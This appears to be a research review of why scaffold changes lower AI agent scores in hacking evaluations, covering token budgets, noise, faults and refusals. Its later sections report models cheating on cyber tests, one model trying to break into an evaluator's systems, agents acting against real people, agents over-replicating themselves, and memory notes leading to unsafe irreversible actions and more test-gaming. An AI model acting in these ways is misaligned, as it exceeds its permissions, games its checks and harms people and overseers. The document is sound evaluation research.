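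An agent's reasoning can also take the place of an action or a message. In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) gave customer-service agents a "think" tool for writing private notes and forced them to use it before every step. GPT-5's success rate fell from 74.8% to 69.6% on shop tasks and from 50.7% to 42.0% on airline tasks, though it rose from 24.9% to 28.7% on phone tasks. In one pair of transcripts, a customer wanted to cancel a single item. An agent without the tool, built on GPT-4o, explained that it could cancel only the whole order, and the customer changed her mind. The agent with the tool wrote a private note about the request, left the rule out of its reply, and got her consent to the wrong action.

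Li and colleagues tested this explanation by inserting the missing information into failed conversations just before the customer's decision. This corrected the agent's next action more often than inserting extra words or the agent's private thoughts. The result is good evidence about customer service, but a hacking agent usually has no customer to inform. The failures in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) are more applicable to hacking agents. With thinking switched on, the model that directed the work sometimes got a calculation wrong because it didn't use its code tool, which it used correctly with thinking switched off. In another case, it treated an online document as inaccessible and never tried to open it.

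*The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) reports that coding agents that favour internal reasoning over interacting with their environment tend to solve fewer problems. This is a correlation, and hard problems may cause both the long reasoning and the failures.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks on which reasoning longer about the same question can make a model less accurate. One task describes an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer and kept returning to the irrelevant numbers. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable. Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose the weakness, and they found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests.

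On ordinary mathematics, much of the apparent decline is an illusion of averaging. Researchers often plot accuracy against the amount of reasoning, counting only the attempts that are still running. Suppose that three of four attempts currently have the right answer, and two of those three then finish. One of the two remaining attempts is right, so accuracy has dropped from 75% to 50% without any answer changing. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, split the change into two parts:

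change in accuracy = change in the answers of attempts still running + change in which attempts are still running.

For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy fell by 4.4 percentage points as the reasoning grew from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. Improved answers raised accuracy by 20.0 points, but easier problems dropped out of the sample, which lowered it by 24.4. Zhou and colleagues also took 379 places in a smaller model's reasoning where it already had a correct answer, and let it continue four times from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, though at 348 of those places all four continuations kept the correct answer.

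*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports larger losses for six models, of 5.6 to 13.4 points between the best moment in a chain of reasoning and its end. It follows individual chains, so the gap cannot come from easy problems finishing early and leaving only harder ones. Part of the gap may come from choosing the best moment afterwards, since the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be above the true value. Models do sometimes lose a correct answer by reasoning for longer, but on ordinary mathematics this is probably too rare to explain large drops.

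Raising the reasoning effort setting has similarly mixed effects. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), more effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark. On physics questions in *CaveBench* (2026), high effort raised the score of one model, Sol, from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered that of another, Gemini, from 15.5% to 8.0%. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a model's technical report, reports that scores did not decline on any of eight reasoning benchmarks as effort increased, but that effort was only loosely linked to success when the model worked as a coding agent.

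Reasoning can lower an agent's score on a single try while widening the range of what it can do. In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026), agents that operate a phone did worse with thinking switched on when they had one try. Thinking made their actions more varied. It helped on steps where their results were inconsistent without it, but hurt where their results were already stable. With eight tries, the thinking agents did better than the others. An attacker who can easily retry would therefore prefer the thinking version, despite its lower one-try score.

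### Too many tools, and unfamiliar ones

Each tool adds a description to the prompt and another option at every step. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reports that a model picked the right tool 92.4% of the time from a list of 15 and 78.2% of the time from a list of 640. When a search program first narrowed a large list to 15 candidates, the model chose better than it did from the full list, so the length of the list caused at least part of the drop.

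*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) finds that similar tools cause more trouble than large numbers of tools, and that easily confused options are the main cause of wrong choices. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) gives the example of two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions. A search program may retrieve the wrong one, and if it retrieves both, the model has to tell them apart from their descriptions. Tool descriptions also use up context. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a set of 58 tools that took up about 55,000 tokens before the agent had read any request, so a large set of tools can cause the same problems as long text.

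A hacking agent with one terminal faces few such choices, but it still has to write its commands in the form the scaffold expects, as GPT-4o's missing newlines showed. Pushkin and colleagues found an extreme formatting failure in Qwen2.5-7B. They gave the model one worked arithmetic example, in which the final number followed a special marker, and scored its answers with a program that looked for the number after that marker. Qwen scored 3.0%. It scored 86.9% when they instead asked it to restate its final answer as a number, so it had solved most of the problems but left out the marker. A scaffold that picks commands out of text by a fixed pattern can fail in the same way.

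Tools can also differ from those a model used in training. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compares scaffolds on CORE-Bench, a benchmark where agents reproduce published research results from the original code. Claude Opus 4.5 resorted to reading images at a rate of 3% in Claude Code, its developer's own scaffold, and 62% in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's scaffold. GPT-5.4 also did this more often in CORE-Agent than in OpenAI's Codex CLI. Fallback methods like this often failed, and those failures account for most of CORE-Agent's lower accuracy.

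A plausible reason is that the models are less familiar with CORE-Agent, because developers may train a model with their own scaffold. The comparison does not establish this, since CORE-Agent also differs in design. Both models could solve each task in at least one scaffold, so the lower score with CORE-Agent did not reflect a lack of ability.

### An experiment with all 32 combinations

Most of these studies change one part of an agent. Real scaffolds contain several, and the parts may affect one another. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, therefore tested every combination of five:

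- planning, an instruction to work out a strategy before acting
- tools, the commands for searching and for submitting an answer
- memory, an instruction to keep track of what the agent has found
- structured reasoning, a fixed format for each step of thought
- reflection, a prompt to assess progress after each step

Each of the five parts is either present or absent, so the full factorial experiment has 2⁵ = 32 agents. Liu ran it with Llama-3.1-8B on 100 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia pages. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the words of the agent's answer overlap with those of the correct answer.

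Liu then repeated the most important comparisons ten times, changing only the random seed. The agent with tools alone averaged 0.233, and the agent with all five parts averaged 0.177, which is 24% lower (p = 0.023). Tools alone scored higher in eight of the ten runs. Liu tried nine other additions to the tools, and all of them averaged lower than tools alone, but the loss was often small. Adding only memory gave 0.227 and adding only planning gave 0.222, and neither differs reliably from 0.233.

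### Shapley values

With 32 scores, there are 16 ways to measure what one part adds, because the other four parts can be present or absent in 16 combinations. The Shapley value, an idea from the theory of cooperative games, condenses these into one number. Imagine assembling the agent one part at a time, in every possible order. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the score at the moment when it joins. For n parts, with v(S) the score of the agent that has the set of parts S, the value of part i is

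φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that lacks part i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

Take a toy agent with two possible parts, tools and memory. It solves 10% of tasks with neither, 30% with tools only, 6% with memory only and 34% with both. There are two orders:

- tools first: tools add 20 points, then memory adds 4
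- memory first: memory takes away 4 points, then tools add 28

The Shapley value of tools is (20 + 28) / 2 = 24 points, and that of memory is (4 − 4) / 2 = 0, which together account for the gain from 10% to 34%. Memory averages zero because it adds 4 points when it can hold the results of tools but subtracts 4 without tools, when it has nothing to record and only lengthens the prompt.

For the real agent, Liu calculated values of +0.177 for tools, +0.028 for structured reasoning, +0.004 for reflection, −0.016 for memory and −0.029 for planning. The 95% interval for planning is −0.055 to −0.003, so its average effect was probably harmful. Planning lowered the score in 15 of its 16 comparisons. Memory's value does not differ reliably from zero.

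### What removing one part at a time can miss

Ablations usually remove one part from a finished agent. The next table compares the effect of removing a part this way with the effect of adding it to an agent that has only tools. All the figures come from Liu's single run of the 32 combinations.

| Part | Added to tools alone | Added last, to the other four parts | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
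| Tools | +0.237 (added to an agent with no parts) | +0.183 | +0.177 |
| Structured reasoning | −0.067 | +0.068 | +0.028 |
| Reflection | −0.072 | 0.000 | +0.004 |
| Memory | −0.104 | −0.044 | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.080 | −0.003 | −0.029 |

Removing structured reasoning from the full agent would lower the score and make it seem valuable, while adding it to an agent with only tools would make it seem harmful. Each conclusion would be correct for the agent tested, but neither would justify a general claim about structured reasoning.

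Removing one part at a time can miss harm that two parts do together. Averaged over ten runs, an agent with tools, structured reasoning and reflection scored 0.220. The score fell to 0.193 without structured reasoning and to 0.215 without reflection, which suggests keeping both. But with both removed, the agent scored 0.233 using tools alone. Each of the two parts seems to make up for harm that the other does.

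Liu also reports a result that seems to contradict all this. An additive model, in which each part contributes a fixed amount whatever else is present, explains 91.6% of the variance in the 32 scores. Adding terms for pairs of parts made the model worse at predicting combinations it had not seen. If effects were additive, a part could not harm one agent and help another, and removing one part at a time would correctly measure each part's effect.

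The large effect of tools helps reconcile the two findings. Agents with tools averaged 0.204 and agents without them 0.043, a difference that accounts for about 86% of the variance. Any model that includes tools will therefore fit well, even if it is wrong about how the other four parts combine. Part of the difference is artificial, because the "tools" part contains the command for submitting an answer, as Liu acknowledges.

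The evidence for reversals is also weaker than the single run suggests. The agent with everything except memory scored 0.254 in that run, the third-best result of the 32, but averaged 0.170 over ten runs, the lowest of the eleven agents compared. Liu's largest example of a reversal relies on the 0.254. An additive model based on the ten-run averages predicts 0.175 for the agent with tools, structured reasoning and reflection, but that agent scored 0.220. The interaction seems real but modest, and Liu does not test this difference across the ten runs.

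The best combination also depended on the task. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, an agent with tools, structured reasoning and reflection solved 43%, compared with 24% for an agent with all five parts and 22% for one with only tools. Adding reflection to tools raised the reported accuracy to 33%. This contradicts Liu's warning that a developer who added parts one at a time would stop at tools alone because any single addition would lower the score.

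### Larger models

With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, the best combination on HotpotQA scored 0.441 and the full agent scored 0.372. That is a lead of 19%, down from 32% with the small model. The 19% comes from only one run, and the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The best of 32 noisy scores will also look better than it is. Adding reflection to tools raised the larger model's score by 0.072, after lowering the small model's score by the same amount. With the larger model, the full agent did about as well as tools alone (0.372 against 0.369).

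Adding the other four parts to tools did not measurably harm or help Claude Haiku 4.5, a more capable model. It scored 0.396 with tools alone and 0.398 with all five parts, a difference within the noise.

Liu's experiment covers question answering and arithmetic, mostly with small models, and allows at most four reasoning steps. An agent that attacks a network may take hundreds, and it has far more to remember and plan. The parts were also just short paragraphs in the prompt. "Memory" was an instruction of about 300 characters to keep track of findings, with no file or database behind it, so its small negative value is weak evidence about the memories in current hacking agents. Liu does not identify why the parts interfere. One control replaced them with meaningless padding of the same length, and the score fell to about 0.03, close to that of an agent with no parts. The padding had therefore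 probably replaced the tools too, so the control doesn't show whether extra length hurts an agent that still has its tools.

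## When does the drop come from the test itself?

Adding a part to the scaffold can lower an agent's score without confusing the model. The agent may run out of tokens sooner, the scores with and without the part may differ by chance, a bug may throw away correct answers, or the new part may block a way of cheating. A tester can check for each of these before drawing conclusions about the model.

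### An agent that runs out of tokens

Suppose a hacking task takes 20 steps, and a plain agent uses 100,000 tokens per step, mostly to reread its growing history. A tester then adds a reviewer, a second copy of the model that checks every action, and the agent now uses 300,000 tokens per step. That ratio is realistic, since *GVS5H* (2026) describes a coding scaffold with a manager and several workers that writes about three times as many tokens as a single call to the model.

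| Token budget | Plain agent | Agent with reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 25 steps, enough to finish | 8 steps, too few |
| 50 million | 500 steps, enough to finish | 166 steps, enough to finish |

Now suppose that, with enough tokens, the plain agent succeeds 50% of the time and the reviewing agent 60%, because the reviewer catches some mistakes. Adding the reviewer then lowers the success rate by 50 percentage points under the smaller budget and raises it by 10 points under the larger one.

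Real test suites contain tasks of many lengths, so the effect is usually more gradual. If a new part triples token use and changes nothing else, then

S(m, h₂, b) = S(m, h₁, b/3).

The new agent scores what the old one would have scored with a third of the budget. The size of the drop depends on how steeply the score rises with the budget at that point.

### Capability as a curve over compute

Hacking agents' success rate rises steeply with their token budget. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that it goes up by roughly the same number of points each time the budget doubles. When AISI raised the budget from 10 million tokens to 50 million, the agents solved about another 8% of the tasks.

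AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so a part of the scaffold that tripled token use would lower the agent's success rate by about 8.5 points at every budget until the curve levelled off. If that part were a reviewer whose corrections added 5 points, it would look harmful along the whole steep stretch of the curve and helpful only near the top.

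McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, draw such curves for AISI much as METR did for Claude Code, using runs with a large budget to work out the score at every smaller one. To judge whether a curve has levelled off, they measure its slope at the largest budget, or cap:

slope = [score at the cap − score at half the cap] / log₁₀ 2.

This is the number of points the agent would gain from ten times the budget if the slope stayed the same. McFadyen and colleagues consider anything under one point weak growth. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models still exceeded that threshold at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds.

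The method counts a run as solved once any submission is correct, so its curve can't fall, even if the agent later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. This limitation matters less for hacking tasks, where the agent succeeds once it finds the flag.

Evaluators often convert scores into a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that, at 80% reliability, the best models' horizon on cyber tasks rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so the trend for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A small token cap can therefore lead evaluators to underestimate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

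The 14-hour figure is rough. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more.

AISI knows that its 2.5-million-token cap and simple scaffold understate what models can do. It keeps both to compare models over time, and because success rates without the cap are too high to calculate a horizon. With the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

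Going far beyond that cap is cheap. A run with a 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on AISI's simulated networks by up to 59%. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* notes that raising the budget takes no special skill from the person running the agent.

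More tokens don't help on every test. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, McFadyen and colleagues measured a gain of only 0.3 points between 16,000 and 10 million tokens. AISI suggests that extra computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens also added only 0.3 points, but the usual budget there was already large. A token cap is unlikely to explain a drop on a test where extra tokens add so little, at least for a scaffold like the one McFadyen and colleagues used.

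### Has anyone seen the sign flip?

AISI's experiments vary the token budget but keep the type of scaffold the same. To let agents use 50 million tokens, AISI gave them a tool that compacts their history, and it says it cannot precisely quantify how much scaffold design and model capability each contributed. The experiments therefore don't directly show that a reviewer or a memory could hurt a hacking agent at one budget and help it at another. This is an inference from the shape of the curve and the number of tokens the extra component uses.

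Researchers have directly tested for a flip with simpler changes. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) switched the reasoning mode of small open models on and off under strict output limits. On school arithmetic with a 512-token limit, Qwen3-8B got 93.1% right without reasoning and 56.9% with it. At 2,048 tokens, the two modes were level. On another set of reasoning questions, answering directly scored 33.3 points higher at 256 tokens, but reasoning overtook it between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens.

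The cause was almost entirely unfinished reasoning. Nie and colleagues write accuracy as

accuracy = F × (accuracy when finished) + (1 − F) × (accuracy when cut off),

where F is the share of answers in which the reasoning ends within the budget. With 512 tokens, 37.4% of the answers finished and 99.0% of those were right, while the rest were right 31.8% of the time, which gives 56.9%. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, did even worse with reasoning under this limit (18.4%) because it reasoned at greater length. So a tight cap can penalise a stronger model more than a weaker one.

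McFadyen and colleagues found a similar crossover with agents. They compared one long attempt with ten short ones at the same total token budget, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, the ten short attempts did better only once the total budget reached somewhere between 5 and 10 million tokens. Below that, each attempt was too short to make much progress.

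The result can also depend on whether the tester holds steps or tokens equal. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) compared three memory and skill add-ons with a plain agent on simulated websites. The agents with add-ons could take up to 10 steps and the plain agent up to 15, a limit that typically kept its token use at or below theirs. On average, the plain agent beat every add-on with all three models tested. With Gemini 3 Flash, it succeeded 44.8% of the time, against 41.0% for the best add-on, and used fewer tokens.

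On the discussion-forum tasks, the plain agent tied with one of the memory designs at 15 steps. It did worse with fewer steps and better with more. A tester who gave both agents the same number of steps would have concluded that memory helped. The plain agent also removed duplicated text from the web pages, which may explain part of its lead.

Other testers deliberately leave the scaffold's own calls out of the agent's limit. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) gives each version of an agent the same 200 actions and doesn't count calls made by the scaffold. This design helps show whether a reviewer's advice improves the agent's actions, but it hides the resources used to produce that advice. Limits that look equal may also differ in practice. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compares three scaffolds whose token use differed by a factor of about 40. Two of them stopped after 40 turns and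 the third only after 15 minutes, and a "turn" could include a different number of model calls in each scaffold.

Teams of agents raise the same problem. Tran and Kiela (2026) report in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that a single agent matches or beats a team when both have the same reasoning-token budget. In a smaller experiment, in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a single agent with a matched token budget still scored 6.5 points below a version that split the work. However, with only 40 tax cases, the experiment could not rule out the budget as the explanation.

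### Chance

An agent rarely gets the same score twice. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models in two scaffolds on 500 programming tasks, with ten runs at each of two temperature settings. The best and worst of ten runs with the same settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied at temperature zero, where a model always chooses the most likely next token, because the software that runs the model rounds and orders its calculations slightly differently each time. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. With 40 tasks instead of 500, this noise would be about 3.5 times as large.

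Testers can reduce the noise by running both scaffolds on the same tasks and comparing them task by task, so that a few unusually hard tasks cannot make one scaffold look worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of size d at the usual 0.05 threshold, a tester needs roughly

n = 7.84 × V / d²

tasks, where V is the variance of the difference between the two scaffolds on a single task. Take the memory from the opening example, which lowered the score from 35% to 20%, so d = 0.15.

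- If each scaffold gets its own set of tasks, V = 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.80 ≈ 0.39, and the tester needs about 135 tasks for each.
- If both get the same tasks, and the memory turns success into failure on 20% of them and failure into success on 5%, then V = 0.25 − 0.15² ≈ 0.23. About 80 tasks are enough.

The 40 tasks in that example were therefore too few, even for a drop of 15 points.

Repeating each task also helps. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) splits the variance into differences between tasks and inconsistency on the same task. More repeats reduce only the second part. If inconsistency accounts for 0.15 of the 0.23, five runs per task reduce it to 0.03, and the tester needs only about 38 tasks. This takes 380 runs instead of 160, but a tester with just 40 hacking tasks may have no alternative.

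Repeated attempts at a task do not count as new tasks. In a worked example in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), two agents attempt five tasks three times each. The analysis first averages each agent's three attempts at each task, which leaves five pairs of scores. The test statistic is 2.41, below the 2.776 needed for statistical significance with five pairs.

Small differences need far more data to confirm. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), comparing coding agents on three runs each put the weaker combination of agent and model ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) studies methods that rewrite a scaffold automatically. Across nine papers on such methods, the median reported improvement was 3.4 points. Confirming a gap of that size on Terminal-Bench would take 23 independent runs of each method, and confirming a gap of 1.2 points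 would take 181.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, give an example of a large drop that may be mostly luck. They ran three models on the same 15 shop tasks in all four scaffolds that come with tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Each cell shows the share of tasks solved in a single attempt.

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
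|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Tool-calling with worked examples | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Actions only | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o's score varied by 0.267, or four tasks, between its best and worst scaffolds. Six tasks changed in one direction and two in the other, which gives a p-value of 0.289. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues then reran one combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with tool-calling, without changing anything, and the score rose from 0.733 to 0.867. That difference of 0.133 is half the largest effect of any scaffold.

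ReAct came last for all three models, which is some evidence of a real effect. Summed over the three models, the best scaffold did better than the worst on 15 tasks and worse on 5 (p ≈ 0.04). That p-value is too low, because the models attempted the same tasks and the best and worst scaffolds were picked after seeing the results.

### Faults in the scaffold or the task

A fault in the test setup can cause a large drop in every run, so more runs won't reveal it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that agents often run into bugs in the scaffold or the benchmark, and METR and Starace found faults in their own comparisons of scaffolds.

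In tau-bench, the tool-calling scaffold ends the whole attempt if the model formats one call incorrectly, while the ReAct scaffold lets it continue. A model that occasionally misplaces a bracket would therefore fail entire tasks with the tool-calling scaffold but lose almost nothing with ReAct. This cannot explain ReAct's low scores, because the difference favors ReAct.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also describe a task that a limit on answer length made impossible. In their benchmark, an agent downloads, cleans and submits trade records. The standard scaffold did nearly all of this work, so a script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, against 97.5 for Claude. When the researchers gave the work to the model instead, it had to write out every record in its answer. One task had 750 records of about 54 tokens each, roughly 40,000 tokens in all, but the output limit was 6,000 or 12,000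 tokens, depending on the model. Even a perfect agent could have submitted at most 30% of the records. All six models scored below 0.13 out of 1, and the researchers left the task out of their main results.

Sometimes both the model and the test contribute to a failure. On another task in that benchmark, GPT-4o began every run by asking for page 0 of a list whose pages start at 1. The server rejected the request with an error marked as retryable. In 14 of 30 runs, GPT-4o eventually asked for page 1 and solved the task. In the other 16, it repeated the same request until it gave up. A clearer error message might have prevented many of those failures.

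### Cheating

Some agents score well by taking shortcuts that the rules forbid, such as looking up a published solution. A scaffold that blocks the shortcut lowers the score without reducing the model's ability to break into a real system.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as using an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach the goal. AISI had a language model review the record of each run on its cyber tests, and found attempts by every model it checked. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates, each based on 475 runs:

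| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The reviewing model may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher. The rates also count all attempts, many of which fail. AISI checks transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results.

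Other evaluators' scores may include a good deal of cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks with web search available. The agents found the flag in 41.5% of runs, but did so without cheating in only 26.1%. Blocking every shortcut could therefore have lowered the average score by as much as 15.4 points without reducing the agents' hacking ability. The drop would probably have been smaller, since some agents that looked up a solution might have solved the task honestly. Kouremetis counted web searches for solutions as cheating even when the prompt had not forbidden them, so the rates are not comparable with AISI's.

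Instructions against cheating worked only partly. The strictest prompt reduced the share of runs with attempted cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. A warning can also disrupt an agent in other ways. The full paper, *Every Model Cheats* (2026), excludes Grok 4.20's results under the milder warning because the agent ended 18 of its 23 tasks within six messages and took no action in 13 of them. A score of zero on those tasks would have looked like a lack of skill, but it could equally have been the result of a refusal.

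In a dangerous-capability test, some cheating is evidence of the ability being tested. AISI once misconfigured a task so that no agent could solve it. A model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The model failed the task under its rules, but attacking a system outside the test is closer to real hacking than finding a planted flag is.

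Safety measures can also change the tools an agent has. AISI had given agents in a cyber test internet access because a real attacker would have it, but in August 2026 it reported that the agents had used that access to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls that followed. If a model now scores lower than a similar one did before the change, the missing tools may be the reason.

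### What to check, and in what order

The order of the checks matters because if an earlier one fails, effort spent on a later one can be wasted. For example, if the scaffold is broken, running it a hundred times only measures the effect of the fault more precisely.

1. Read a sample of the failed runs from both versions of the agent. Look for rejected commands, lost answers and runs that end before the agent has done anything, and confirm that somebody can solve each task.
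2. Look for cheating in the successful runs of both versions, and recalculate the scores without it. If the drop disappears, the new part probably only blocked a shortcut.
3. Count how many runs reached the token, turn or time limit, and plot the score against the budget. If the curve for the lower-scoring agent is still rising at the cap, raise the cap and run both versions again.
4. Compare the two versions task by task, with enough tasks and repeats to detect a drop of the size that would change a decision.

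## Is the agent less able or less willing?

A drop in score that remains after all these checks may still not reflect a loss of ability. An agent that refuses a hacking task gets the same zero as one that tries and fails. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. A propensity is what the system tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system that communicates well but is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks because it has little tendency to manipulate people.

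If an agent can't complete a task without trying, its score is a product:

success rate = share of tasks attempted × success rate on the tasks attempted.

Suppose an agent attempts 90% of a set of hacking tasks and solves half of those, for a score of 45%. A tester then adds a prompt to reason carefully before acting. The agent now attempts only 40% of the tasks and solves 60% of those, so its score falls to 24%. Its success rate on the tasks it attempts has risen, but that may be because it refused the hardest ones. With the prompt, the share of the set it is able to solve could be anywhere from 24%, if it would have failed every task it refused, to 84%, if it would have solved them all. Without the prompt, the same calculation gives a range of 45% to 55%. Because these ranges overlap, the tester can't tell from the two scores whether the agent's ability rose or fell.

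A few lines in a prompt can make a model less willing to do a harmful task. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that when the system prompt included a refusal policy, the model reasoned about the policy and refused harmful requests far more often. The result was similar for agents.

### Reasoning and self-replication

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested how often agents copy themselves more than a task requires. They ran 21 models, counting thinking and non-thinking modes separately, in two simulated workplaces. In one, the agent runs an overloaded online service and can relieve the load by starting copies of itself. In the other, the agent has to keep the service available while an automatic process repeatedly shuts down copies of it. The instructions never mention copying.

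Each model had ten trials per scenario. Replication means that the agent started at least one copy. Overuse means that it made more copies than it needed. Three models ran with thinking both off and on:

| Scenario and model | Replication, thinking off → on | Overuse, thinking off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Overload, Qwen3-8b | 90% → 80% | 70% → 50% |
| Overload, Qwen3-32b | 100% → 100% | 100% → 80% |
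| Overload, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Shutdowns, Qwen3-8b | 60% → 60% | 0% → 0% |
| Shutdowns, Qwen3-32b | 100% → 100% | 70% → 40% |
| Shutdowns, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% → 90% | 70% → 50% |

(The paper's main table swaps the two Qwen3-32b results for the shutdown scenario. The appendix has them in the right order.)

Overuse fell in all four comparisons where it changed. With ten trials per setting, none of these drops is statistically significant on its own (the smallest p-value is 0.37). Four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight, so the evidence that thinking reduces overuse is suggestive at best.

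Whatever its true size, the effect is little evidence of a change in ability, because nearly all the agents that overused less with thinking on still replicated about as often as before. Other comparisons in the study support this reading. Under overload, Qwen-2.5-72b and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated in every trial, but Qwen made too many copies every time and Claude never did. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues added a clause forbidding the agent to consume the cluster's resources, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from replicating in every trial to replicating in none, and o4-mini fell from 90% to 20%. Adding a clause cannot have removed these agents' ability to replicate. Claude Sonnet 4 still replicated in all ten trials despite the clause.

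The measure depends partly on ability, because an agent has to judge when it has made enough copies. In one record of Qwen3-8b's thinking, the load still looked too high after the agent added a copy. The agent considered that the copy might not be running yet, or that the reading might be out of date, and checked before adding more. When run without thinking, it tended to add several copies at once. Checking first looks more like care in reading the situation than reluctance to replicate, and it can't be relied on to limit copying if someone orders the agent to make as many copies as possible.

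The study also made it fairly easy for agents to replicate themselves. They had direct access to the system that starts copies, and for commercial models a copy contained only the agent's software and settings, because the model stayed on its developer's servers.

### Notes from harmless chores

Memory can make an agent less careful. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had models do minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The first time the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session, the scaffold loaded the note and the agent faced a simulated task with much higher stakes, such as changing where a company's payments go. Liang and colleagues counted an irreversible action as unsafe if the agent took it without first asking the user or running a check that would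 have exposed a problem.

They also measured cheating on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by violating the specification. For this experiment, the notes came from ten sessions in which the agent had correctly updated outdated tests.

| Model | Unsafe actions without memory | Unsafe actions with notes | Change in ImpossibleBench cheating |
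|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 80% | +4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 54% | +19 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 39% | +16 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | +45 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 5% | +1 point |

The unsafe-action rates cover 200 scenarios in which the agent should have asked the user. The agents had formed their notes while coding, but the effect extended to everyday matters such as housing and immigration, where they were about as likely to act unsafely.

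Many notes turned a single request into a standing rule. A model judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. But narrower notes were almost as harmful, so a tester can't find the problem just by reading the notes.

Opus 4.8's cheating rate on ImpossibleBench rose from 29% to 74%. Part of the rise came from more runs finishing, because Liang and colleagues counted runs that hit the 300-message limit as honest. Among finished runs, the rate rose from 60% to 95% for Opus 4.8, but only from 88% to 95% for Opus 4.7. Neither rate measures willingness to cheat alone, because an agent that cheats also tends to finish sooner.

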